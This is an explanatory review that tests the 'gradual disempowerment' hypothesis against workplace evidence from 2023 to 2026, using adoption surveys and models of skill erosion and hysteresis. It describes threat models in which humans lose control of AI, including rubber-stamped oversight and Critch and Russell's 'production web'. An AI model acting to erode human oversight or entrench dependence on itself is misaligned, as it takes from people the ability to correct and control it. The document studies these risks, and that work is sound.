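# Testing gradual disempowerment predictions against workplace evidence, 2023 to 2026

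## What gradual disempowerment predicts for early delegation to AI

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover. Most other work on existential risk from AI deals with a powerful system that acquires its own goals and seizes control. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems did exactly what people asked. Firms, officials and ordinary users would hand over one task after another, each time because it made sense in that case, until the economy, the culture and the state depended little on people and responded less and less to what they wanted.

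Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors named the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). *Position* (2025), a shorter version presented at a machine-learning conference that July, warns of "an effectively irreversible loss of human influence" over the systems that society depends on. Most of what the papers describe lies in a future with far more capable AI. The opening stage, if there is one, would look like what people have been doing in offices since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They have been handing writing, coding, customer service and analysis to language models, which are AI systems that produce text and increasingly carry out whole tasks from written instructions.

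Delegation here means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise have handled. Human oversight means that a person checks, corrects or stops an AI system's work, and understands enough to do so effectively. If a claims handler at an insurer approves every payout that a model recommends and could not explain why any of them is right, the firm has a human check on paper but no oversight in this sense. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes detecting this "rubber-stamping" by sending reviewers decisions that they ought to flag and counting how many they let through. A commenter replied that such a test would miss failures of the institution around the reviewer, such as a firm staying quiet about an error because it fears liability.

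People can delegate decisions without being disempowered. Long before AI, they delegated decisions to managers, lawyers and civil servants but kept the power to change the goals and rules or take the authority back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered when they have lost practical influence over important decisions and also have no realistic means of restoring it. A count of delegated tasks does not directly measure either condition.

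### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why large societal systems serve human interests tolerably well. Wars and pollution are exceptions, but over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Part of the explanation is that people control these systems explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The less obvious part is that the systems need people to function. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably willing, and a company whose staff can quit or refuse an order has to take some account of them, whatever its formal rules.

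AI that can do the labor and the thinking removes that need. The explicit controls remain, but they lose the backing that human participation gave them. On this account, AI may also pursue an institution's targets harder than human staff would, which would widen any gap between those targets and what is good for people. The systems also affect one another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, so a state that might have corrected an economy drifting away from human interests comes under that economy's influence. *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours' summary of the argument, gives the example of a corporate board that overrules its AI's advice and sees the share price fall because the AI's strategy was better. The board still has its authority and nobody has deceived it, but using that authority against the AI's advice lowers the share price.

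Why would firms let this happen? The authors name four drivers of economic adoption:

- **Competitive pressure.** Firms that hand work and decisions to capable AI become faster and cheaper, and firms that insist on close human control fall behind them.
- **Scalability.** A skilled person takes years to train and nobody can copy one. A firm can copy a model for the price of the computing power.
- **Governance gaps.** AI spreads faster than regulators can work out what to require of it.
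- **Anticipatory disinvestment.** Firms and individuals spend less on human training and hiring because they expect AI to do the work later.

Unlike the rest, anticipatory disinvestment requires only an expectation about what AI will do, which matters for early evidence. A firm can stop training junior analysts in 2025 because it expects AI to do their work in 2028. If AI disappoints, the firm will still be short of analysts in 2028. The expectation can also help to fulfill itself, since a shortage of trained people makes even mediocre AI more attractive.

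In a May 2025 follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Douglas disagreed with the many readers who took the whole argument to be about competition. He wrote that society already contains patterns that seek influence, and that technology, like some drugs, can lead people into self-destructive behavior with no competitive benefit. On his reading, the hypothesis would also cover employees who rely on a chatbot because it is pleasant and saves effort. This makes the account more realistic but harder to test, because evidence that firms feel little competitive pressure would rule out only one of the causes it proposes.

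"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, and may become much richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure what they need even though the economy as a whole is growing. David Duvenaud, a co-author, illustrated the relative kind in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. His example was the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly failed to share in the new wealth. A common reply is that total prosperity will grow faster than the human share shrinks. If so, that would address the concern about absolute disempowerment but not the concern about relative disempowerment.

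Parts of the gradual disempowerment argument predate 2025. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning favors goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, over the harder goals behind them, such as less crime. Society would drift toward the measurable goals without a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a story about a "production web", in which companies automate their management because automated rivals close deals faster. These companies come to prefer trading with other automated companies, and eventually a group of them can supply one another with no human involvement. People cannot agree on when to slow this down, and by the time the web has become harmful, they depend on it for basic needs.

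### Five predictions

The argument in these works implies some predictions about the workplace, though none of the works lists them, and five are concrete enough to compare with data.

| Prediction | Standing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms feel forced to automate | Stated, as competitive pressure | Firms that hold back do as well as those that adopt, and their managers feel free to wait |
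| Human checking declines | Stated as a pressure on firms; the actual decline is a short inference | Checking keeps pace as delegation grows |
| Skills and institutional knowledge run down | Inferred | Long-term users of AI work as well without it as they did before |
| Investment in junior staff falls | Inferred, from anticipatory disinvestment | Heavy adopters hire and train as many beginners as similar firms do |
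| Labor's share of income falls | Stated, as part of relative disempowerment | The share holds while AI does a growing part of the work |

The prediction about skills has the least direct basis in the text, because Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss skill decay or the loss of institutional knowledge, meaning what a firm's staff know about how things work there and why. The inference is that people who stop doing a task get out of practice, and in time become worse at judging whether the AI has done it well and at taking it back. Their nominal power to withdraw the work then becomes hard to use, which is the kind of loss that the hypothesis describes at the scale of a society. Critch and Russell came close to this with an analogy to some ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.

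The link to junior staff is closer, since anticipatory disinvestment concerns spending on human skill, and many firms do that spending through entry-level jobs. But "Gradual Disempowerment" does not mention junior hiring, so if junior hiring turned out to be unaffected, that would weaken the inference more than the paper's original argument.

All five outcomes could also have ordinary causes. Firms often adopt useful tools under competitive pressure, high interest rates reduce junior hiring, and labor's share of income can fall because of automation without language models. A match between prediction and data is therefore weak evidence for gradual disempowerment unless there is also evidence that the change is hard to undo.

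### Limits of the test

The most basic difficulty in testing these predictions is timing. Kulveit and colleagues say only "soon", though they quote a passage by Andrew Critch that refers to 2030 to 2050. A defender can therefore accept almost any result from 2026 that shows little disempowerment and say the process has hardly begun.

The claims also depend on AI becoming more capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share, sometimes implicitly. If AI had stalled in 2023, a stable workplace would not have been evidence for or against the hypothesis, but AI kept improving. The economists Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the effective price of AI output at a fixed level of capability has been falling by about 94 percent a year. They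 measure capability by benchmark scores, whose link to economic value they call uncertain. Even so, each further year of cheaper and better models makes insufficient capability a weaker explanation for a missing effect.

Good news about jobs, such as rising wages, cannot refute the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. "Gradual Disempowerment" includes a figure in which wages rise at first and collapse later, since people can earn more for a time while AI makes them more productive and the remaining human tasks are scarce. Christiano expected the same, writing that "People really will be getting richer for a while." This prediction is coherent but hard to test, because ordinary, beneficial adoption also implies rising wages. If both accounts make wage growth through 2026 about equally likely, observing it does not favor either one. A modest fall in wages would also be ambiguous, since a defender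 could read it as an early collapse and a skeptic as a recession. Evidence on whether people check AI's work, how well they perform without AI, and how hard it is to go back to working without it is more useful, because the two accounts imply different results.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, when results from 2023 and 2024 were already public, so those results can fit the argument but cannot count as successful forecasts. The claim about competition predates more of the evidence, because Critch and Russell had published it by June 2023. The predictions about skills and junior hiring are the weakest as forecasts, because anyone who derives them from the paper in late 2026 can already see much of the evidence. Their agreement with that evidence should therefore count for less.

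Part of the trouble is that the hypothesis itself is unclear and disputed. One commenter on Douglas's post, who had clearly thought about the subject, said they could not form a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims. Douglas also listed the main counterarguments he had met: people could keep pace by owning shares in the AI economy, aligned AI could help solve the problem, and humanity will have every incentive to solve it anyway. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are. Workplace evidence from the first few years can do little to settle these disputes, which are about property rights and politics in a much more automated world, but it can be used to test whether the proposed mechanism operates at small scale.

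### The authors' own metrics

Kulveit and colleagues recognized the problem of measurement and proposed tracking economic indicators, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. In May 2025 Douglas said that building such indicators was the project he most wished he could do himself, but that he was not trying to do it. Others have since started on parts of this work.

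Measurement of AI's share of GDP has advanced the furthest. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, acknowledges in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the accounts have no line for AI, so Korinek and McKelvey built their own estimate. They imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island that imports electricity and human labor and exports AI services. The island's GDP is the value of its final products minus those imports. For 2025, they add $110 billion of computing for training models to $164 billion of revenue from AI services, then subtract about $23 billion for power and labor to get $251 billion. Their estimates for 2023 and 2024 are $42 billion and $102 billion. They do not express these figures as shares of GDP, but US GDP was roughly $28 trillion in 2023 and $31 trillion in 2025, so AI's share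 rose from about 0.15 percent to about 0.8 percent.

That is fast growth from a very small base, and the estimates are uncertain. Korinek and McKelvey assume that computing splits about equally between training models and running them, and that service revenue is one and a half times the cost of the computing behind it. The choice of price index matters even more. Once they adjust for quality, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion in 2023 prices, about the size of the US economy. That figure is what the same AI capability would have cost at 2023 prices, so it doesn't measure AI's share of the economy.

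This measure is also an imperfect test of the hypothesis. About $110 billion of the 2025 total is investment in new models, which rises with AI companies' budgets whether or not offices delegate more tasks. The estimate also doesn't measure who controls the activity it counts. A bank's use of AI adds to AI GDP in the same way whether its analysts question every output or it pays out on whatever the model recommends.

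For corporate decisions, the closest evidence comes from surveys of chief executives. Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026) reports that executives in an IBM survey estimated that AI makes 25 percent of operational decisions without human intervention, and that they expect 48 percent by 2030. These decisions concern price updates, stock allocation, rerouted shipments and automatic fixes for technical incidents. Kulveit and colleagues asked about major decisions, and for those the survey recorded only attitudes: 64 percent of the executives were comfortable basing big strategic choices on AI-generated input. IBM's *2026 CEO Study* (2026) describes AI as making tactical and operational decisions "backed by human judgement", which is hard to reconcile with "without human intervention". IBM sells AI services, and no one appears to have checked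 the executives' estimates against company records.

Gartner's *Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability Overhauls* (2026) covers similar topics, using responses from 469 senior executives. Of these, 54 percent said that their automation was limited to specific tasks, and only 13 percent expected that to still be true at the end of 2028. Another 27 percent expected their organizations to run mainly without human intervention by then. The survey is a poor measure of delegation but more useful as evidence of expectations, which drive anticipatory disinvestment.

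It is unclear whether anyone tracks how much AI systems spend without supervision. Korinek and McKelvey count spending on AI, which is a different quantity. A company can pay a lot for a model that controls no spending, while a cheap AI purchasing agent can place orders worth millions.

Broader trackers have begun to appear. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is based on the hypothesis and aims to gather indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government. In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched public indicators covering labor markets, growth and adoption. Official statistics are further behind. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index that would combine surveys with usage data from AI providers, and later a reform of the national accounts to identify AI-related capital, services and shifts in labor.

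*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a large study of real conversations with AI assistants. The researchers tried to measure disempowerment directly in individuals by looking for signs that users were losing control of their own beliefs and choices, for example by letting the assistant script a personal decision and then apparently following the script word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential for this became more common over time, but the researchers could not establish why. Applying the finding to firms would require separate workplace evidence, because a person can defer to a chatbot in private life and still supervise AI closely at work.

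## How to tell a ratchet from reversible adoption

People who use AI more this year than last may simply find it more useful. Gradual disempowerment requires a ratchet, meaning adoption that makes its own reversal harder, so that people keep using AI after the conditions that justified it have gone. The alternative is reversible diffusion, in which use rises and falls with AI's usefulness and price, and going back is no harder after years of use than after weeks.

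Suppose a translator starts using a language model because it is cheap and fast, and then the price triples. Under reversible diffusion, the translator goes back to translating by hand if the time saved no longer justifies the price. Under a ratchet, the translator has become worse at translating by hand, so the tool still looks like the better choice. The two cases differ only in the translator's history. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it means that restoring earlier conditions does not restore the earlier state. Three models from the autumn of 2026 show how AI use could produce it.

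### A model of skill loss

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a large population of workers who all do the same task, each with or without AI. A person working without AI earns $s$, their unaided skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. A person working with AI earns $b$, whatever their own skill. The number $b$ represents everything that makes AI worth using, including its quality and price.

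Skill changes with what the worker does. Practice steadily closes the gap to full skill, and reliance on AI steadily wears skill away:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \lambda(1-s) \ \text{ without AI}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -\lambda s \ \text{ with AI}.$$

Workers also reconsider how they work, at a rate $\lambda_R$. Each time, a worker looks at a randomly chosen colleague and, if that colleague works the other way, copies them with probability

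$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(\text{colleague's pay} - \text{own pay}).$$

Lambiotte sets $\beta$ at 0.8, which gives a worker a 50 percent chance of copying a colleague who earns the same and a 70 percent chance of copying one who earns 0.5 more. Workers can see what the colleague earns but not what they would earn after switching. An AI user who copies a skilled colleague therefore has to rely on their own rusty skill.

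These rules give a simple equation for the share $x$ of workers who use AI:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_R\,\beta\,x(1-x)(b - h),$$

where $h$ is the average skill of the people working without AI. AI use spreads when it pays better than $h$ and retreats when it pays worse.

The remaining quantity is the speed of skill change relative to the speed of behavior change, $\rho = 2\lambda/\lambda_R$. In Lambiotte's main case, $\rho = 0.4$, so if people reconsider about once a week, their skills adapt over about five weeks.

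### Up to 1.1 and back to 0.6

In a population of experts who all work without AI, $h = 1$. If a few of them try AI when $b$ is 0.9, they earn less than their colleagues and AI use dies out. It spreads only if $b$ is above 1. If a vendor then cuts its prices and $b$ rises to 1.1, everyone eventually comes to rely on AI and unaided skill decays toward zero.

Then prices go up and $b$ falls to 0.6. A population that had never used AI would not adopt it at this price, since an expert earns 1 without it, but these workers are no longer experts. Anyone who quits AI starts out earning almost nothing among colleagues who earn 0.6, and needs about four and a half weeks of practice to catch up. During that time they reconsider about once a week, and at first they go back to AI in 74 percent of those comparisons. Lambiotte's equations imply that only about one quitter in sixteen lasts long enough to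 catch up. On average, each quitter leads about 0.6 AI users to quit before going back, so the number of quitters shrinks to zero. Everyone stays on AI and earns 0.6, down from 1 before they adopted it.

People who rely on AI return to working without it only when the level of AI assistance, $b$, falls below about 0.32, the return threshold. Lambiotte checked this figure by simulating 20 unskilled holdouts among 10,000 AI users. The holdouts' chance of bringing AI use below half fell to zero as $b$ rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

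Without skill loss, everyone's skill stays at 1, so people adopt AI when $b$ rises above 1 and drop it when $b$ falls below 1. At $b = 0.6$, they all go back to working alone. In this model, skill loss therefore lowers the point at which experts give up AI without changing the point at which they adopt it.

A temporary advantage also has to last long enough for workers to stay on AI after it ends. In another set of simulations, Lambiotte let workers occasionally pick a way of working at random and temporarily raised $b$ from 0.6 to 1.2. Counting in weeks as before, the population never stayed on AI after a 15-week boost, stayed in 30 percent of runs after a 16-week boost, and stayed in every run after a 17-week boost. When skills eroded at a quarter of the speed, the boost had to last about 37 weeks.

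### Why relearning sets the return threshold

The return threshold depends on how much skill people can rebuild after quitting AI before they relapse. How fast they lose skill doesn't affect it, because in a population that has long relied on AI, a person's skill is already near zero by the time they quit, whether it took two months or two years to disappear.

The calculation is short if pay has almost no effect on whom people copy. A holdout surrounded by AI users then relapses at rate $\lambda_R/2$, which means after two weeks on average if people reconsider weekly. Skill after a time $t$ without AI is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaged over the time that holdouts spend without AI, this comes to

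$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \lambda_R/2} = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

Holdouts convert more people than they lose only if their average skill is higher than $b$, so this average is the return threshold for $b$. When $\rho = 0.4$, the threshold is 0.29. Letting pay matter raises it to 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts relapse first, which raises the average skill of those who remain.

Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while changing the speed of erosion does not affect it. When $b$ lies between the two thresholds, the speed of erosion determines how many workers must use AI before the population tips into dependence. At $b = 0.6$, the tipping point is about 71 percent of workers if skills erode at half the speed of relearning, and about 48 percent if they erode at twice that speed.

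Employers and researchers should therefore measure whether staff can regain a lost skill in time, as well as how quickly they lose it, because recovery decides whether they can return to unaided work. Averages can also mislead. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70 percent of workers using AI and an average skill of 0.6. The population returned to unaided work when non-users held most of the skill, but everyone ended up using AI when AI users held most of it. A unit of skill counted for about three times as much in a non-user as in an AI user, whose skill was still declining.

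### When AI output is all alike

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, built a closely related model around a force that works against skill loss. Texts and ideas produced with AI tend to resemble one another, so each is worth less when many people produce them. Work with AI yields $b_a - cx$, where $c$ is the strength of this penalty and $x$ is again the share of AI users. Work without AI yields $b_h s$, and skill cannot fall below a floor $\eta$. People also switch at random between the two, at a rate $m$.

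In the simplest version, the population can have two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill and one with much AI use and low skill, only if

$$b_h(1-\eta) - c > 8m.$$

The term $b_h(1-\eta)$ is the unaided pay that a worker can lose through disuse, and $c$ is how much the pay for AI work falls when everyone does it. Random switching pulls the population toward an even mix. This pull resists tipping least when half the workers use AI, which gives the $8m$ term. A ratchet is possible only if the loss from disuse outweighs both the fall in pay for AI work and the effect of random switching.

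With $b_h = 1$, $\eta = 0$, $c = 0.25$ and $m = 0.002$, the left side is 0.75 and the right side 0.016, so the condition holds easily. As AI improves, the population jumps to high use when $b_a$ reaches about 0.925. If AI then gets worse, the population stays there until $b_a$ has dropped to about 0.325. (The likeness to Lambiotte's 0.32 is a coincidence, since the two results come from different settings.)

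But those switching points exaggerate the trap, because they come from a shortcut that gives people who work without AI the average skill of the whole population, when such people keep in practice. Frigerio and colleagues also tracked each person's skill separately. When skills changed about as fast as behavior, the switching points moved to about 0.96 and 0.79, and the gap between them shrank from 0.60 to 0.17. When skills changed nearly three times as fast as behavior, the gap disappeared. The size of the ratchet depends heavily on how long people stick with one way of working, which Frigerio and colleagues suggest estimating from long-run records of AI use.

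More varied AI output has a counterintuitive drawback in the model. It weakens the sameness penalty, which is the main limit on AI use. Cutting $c$ from 0.25 to 0.10 barely changed the point of adoption, from 0.96 to 0.95, but lowered the point of return from 0.79 to 0.65.

### Losing the ability to adapt

In both of these models, anyone who stays off AI long enough regains full skill, and the trap arises because too few people do so. In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, Battu (2026) considers a worse possibility, in which a worker or an organization keeps declining even after giving up AI entirely.

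The quantity that declines is adaptive capacity, $z$, meaning the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain it by exploring: they diagnose a fault themselves, try alternatives and throw some away. An AI system that supplies finished answers displaces this activity. With Battu's illustrative numbers, the amount of exploration is $e = 0.85 - 0.60a$, where $a$ is the intensity of AI use from 0 to 1, and

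$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 4e\,z^2(1-z) - (1-e)\,z.$$

The first term is growth through exploration and the second is decay. Growth depends on $z^2$ because an hour of exploration teaches more in a place that still has mentors, working routines and people who know the field. Capacity can hold steady above zero only where $4e\,z(1-z) = 1-e$. Since $z(1-z)$ is at most 1/4, $e$ must be at least 1/2, so AI use $a$ can be at most about 0.58. Above that level, capacity decays toward zero.

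If capacity $z$ has fallen below a critical level, it keeps falling even if the organization stops using AI, and only deliberate rebuilding can reverse the decline. With these numbers, the critical level at zero AI use is about 0.05, so an organization would have to lose nearly all its capacity before this happened. Other numbers would put the level higher. The effect also depends on the assumption that capacity helps to build capacity more than proportionally. Battu notes that recovery is smooth under the opposite assumption. He also notes that AI would raise capacity if it prompted people to explore more, for example by asking for their diagnosis before giving its own.

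The loss would also be easy to miss, because a team with low capacity can still do its usual work efficiently, and the damage appears only when the work changes. A team could therefore pass a test of unaided skill on routine tasks even after losing its ability to handle something new.

### What the models assume

Nobody has fitted any of these models to workplace data, so their numbers are not estimates for any real office. The models show that a ratchet could arise from a few plausible assumptions, and they help describe what one would look like.

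Some of the models' assumptions make a ratchet more likely than it would be in practice. Workers in the models of Lambiotte and of Frigerio and colleagues copy what pays now and do not look ahead. A worker who knew that a few weeks of practice would raise their pay from 0.6 toward 1 might well do the practice, and an employer might pay for it. Firms can also hire skilled people from outside, which the models do not allow. Lambiotte's main version gives every AI user the same pay, although in many jobs experts get more out of AI than beginners do. In one variant where skill also improved AI-assisted work, the gap between the switching points narrowed from 0.24 to 0.05.

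Other assumptions make a ratchet less likely in the models. Two of the three always allow full recovery, though some real skills may be harder to relearn after long disuse. None of the models includes competition between firms, cuts in training budgets or managers who order their staff to use AI. All three assume that skills erode, so evidence on whether this happens has to come from the experiments on unaided skill.

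### AI as normal technology

The best-developed rival to gradual disempowerment is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because developers have to turn capabilities into useful products, users have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change how they work. They also expect people and organizations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work. This last claim contradicts the prediction that human checking declines.

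In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They also separated deployment, which gives people access to AI, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT users first got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent used them on any given day. In a 2024 survey, 12 percent of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Those figures are now old, but the argument does not depend on them, because malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing their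 decisions to a chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their emphasis somewhat since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe existing institutions as an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that automates AI research. He and Kapoor had already conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that such a break would make this more likely.

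Slow adoption is consistent with gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a process of small steps, and a change that takes forty years can still be a ratchet. They and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about whether liability rules, professional standards and organizational habits will keep people in charge as AI takes over more of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor see these as limits outside the AI system that a better model cannot remove, while Kulveit and colleagues think they hold only as long as institutions need people.

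Reversible diffusion is also a stricter claim than any that Narayanan and Kapoor make. Few societies that have electricity could go back to living without it. Their example of a persistent bottleneck is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of not modernizing are plain. So evidence that offices cannot easily give up AI would count against reversible diffusion but not against "AI as Normal Technology". Evidence that people had stopped controlling what AI does at work would count against both.

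### Why rising adoption decides nothing

The adoption evidence cited by both sides of this debate may bear on how fast AI is spreading, but it has almost no bearing on whether the spread can be undone. Enthusiasts point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months is too short for the hard parts of diffusion even to begin. More recently, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, argued that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable."

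The reason is that AI has kept getting better. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. In Lambiotte's terms, $b$ has been rising. Under both accounts, experts start using AI when $b$ rises above 1, whether or not they will later lose their skills. Skill loss may speed up adoption once it is under way, but so may word of mouth, better products or pressure from executives. The steepness of the adoption curve is therefore not evidence for or against a ratchet.

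The two accounts make different predictions only when $b$ falls. It has not fallen for the world as a whole, but it often falls for particular people, such as when a vendor raises its prices, an update makes a model worse at a certain job, an employer bans a tool, or a service goes down for a day.

Even then, some setbacks can't distinguish a ratchet from reversible adoption. If AI assistance is worth three times what a worker could ever do alone and a price rise cuts that to twice, the worker will keep paying in either case. To distinguish them, the value of the assistance has to fall below what the worker could once do unaided. Brief outages have a similar weakness. If everyone goes back to AI as soon as service returns, that shows very little, because the benefit has also returned to its earlier level.

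A cleaner test compares people who face the same tool at the same price but have different histories of using AI. If long-time users keep paying for a tool that similar people who never adopted it would turn down, past use explains part of the difference. But early adopters may have been the people with the most to gain, so random assignment would be better. Battu proposes an experiment along these lines, which would bring teams to the same final level of AI use by different routes. If only the final level affects how teams handle new problems, the ratchet explanation is unnecessary. If the route also has an effect, and targeted retraining closes the gap between teams, that is good evidence of hysteresis.

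### Five tests

The models, together with the argument about competition and oversight, imply five observable differences between a ratchet and reversible diffusion.

1. **The cost of going back grows with length of use.** At Lambiotte's settings, an expert who relies on AI for five weeks needs about 2.3 weeks of practice to get back to a skill of 0.6. After ten weeks of reliance it takes 3.9 weeks. Under reversible diffusion, people may still need some time to readjust, but no more after three years than after one month. The comparison has to include recent adopters. In the model the cost levels off at 4.6 weeks, because skill cannot fall below zero, so people with two and three years of use could look identical even in a population that was firmly stuck.

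2. **Use stays high when AI becomes dearer, worse or unavailable.** Under a ratchet, people pay the higher price, put up with the worse model, or look for another AI system when theirs is down. Where they can find none, the work waits. Reversible diffusion predicts that use falls to roughly what people without a history of AI use would choose, and that during an outage staff do the work themselves about as well as they did before they had AI. The right baseline is their own earlier unaided work. Measured against AI-assisted work, almost any withdrawal looks like a disaster.

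3. **The people, skills and records needed for return run down.** A bank might stop training analysts to value a company from scratch and stop writing down how its best analysts do it, because the model produces a valuation on request. Under reversible diffusion, it keeps enough of this knowledge to start again or can buy it back at ordinary wages. One bank that has let its analysts go can hire from the others, so the test is more telling for a whole industry than for a single firm. Cuts to junior hiring also happen in every downturn. The thing to watch is whether hiring and training recover when demand does.

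4. **Those who keep human work or review lose ground even at equal quality.** This test concerns the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it is the hardest to run cleanly. A firm that pays people to check everything may lose customers simply because it charges more, and that is ordinary competition. The result favors a ratchet if the firm loses more than its extra cost explains, and if its position worsens as more of its rivals automate. That could happen if clients came to build their own systems around instant replies. Reversible diffusion predicts that careful firms keep the customers who value the care, and that latecomers can adopt AI without a lasting penalty. The sameness penalty in the model by Frigerio and colleagues would even work in favor of holdouts, since their output becomes more distinctive as everyone else's converges.

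5. **Checking falls faster than AI errors do.** Less checking is sensible when there is less to catch. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 documents and staff properly check 80 of them. On average, two faulty documents get through. If a newer model makes half as many mistakes but staff now check only 8 documents, between four and five get through, although the AI has improved. Reversible diffusion predicts that checking keeps pace with the number and seriousness of errors, and that it goes back up after a bad update or an expensive mistake. A firm that wanted to resume checking and no longer had anyone competent to do it would be showing signs of a ratchet.

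None of these results would be conclusive alone. Habit, long contracts and inertia can all keep people using a tool they would not choose again, even if they have lost no skill. The evidence for a ratchet would be convincing if several of the five results appeared in the same workplaces, and if it first became harder to go back to working without the tool and people kept using it as a result.

### Dependence without loss of influence

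Proving that a ratchet exists would not prove disempowerment. The three models represent skill, pay and habits, but not control over what the work is for. People can depend completely on a tool and keep that control. A finance department that could not function for a day without spreadsheets still decides what goes into the budget.

A firm whose managers approve every AI recommendation unread might still be able to drop the system tomorrow without much difficulty. In that case, the managers have lost practical influence over the decisions but could take it back whenever they chose.

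How hard or expensive it is to go back, whether use persists, and the state of skills and records mostly show whether people could return to working without AI. The evidence on checking bears more directly on whether people still influence the work in the meantime, and the fate of firms that keep human review shows what firms give up to keep that influence. An outage that halts an office is therefore strong evidence of dependence but only weak evidence of disempowerment. The evidence of disempowerment is stronger if, while the system was running, the office also could not tell when its AI was wrong.

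## How far AI use has spread and whether competition is forcing it

AI use at work has grown since 2023 on every long-running measure, but its level differs widely between measures. In the autumn of 2026, the share of US businesses using AI was 25 percent in Census Bureau figures and 57 percent in the payment records of Ramp, a corporate card company. Both figures can be right, because they cover different firms and are based on different things.

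### Adoption from 2023 to 2026

The main official US data on firms' AI use come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has asked firms every two weeks since September 2023 whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. At first it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". That wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, and since November 2025 the question has covered any business function (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives figures from before the change. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives figures from after it.

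The polling firm Gallup asks employees how often they use AI. Its latest results are in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the news site The Decoder published a chart that goes back to 2023. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, measures AI use among firms with at least ten employees, and The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* reports its figures. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the share of Ramp's business customers that pay for AI.

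| Source | Who counts as a user | 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, via Tabarrok | US firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | 3.7% | About 10% (late 2025) |
| Census Bureau, via Kent Applied | US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | – | 25.0% (November 2026) |
| Gallup, with 2023 from The Decoder | US employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more | 21% | 53% (August 2026) |
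| Same | US employees who use AI at work daily | 4% | 16% (August 2026) |
| Eurostat, via The Sofia Globe | EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI | 8.1% | 20% (2025) |
| Kharazian | Ramp customers that pay for AI | – | 56.8% (October 2026) |

The two Census rows do not form one series because the Bureau broadened its question, which raised the measured share from about 10 percent to about 17 percent without any sudden change in what firms were doing. The share rose under both wordings. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the rate under the old wording grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Under the new wording, it rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

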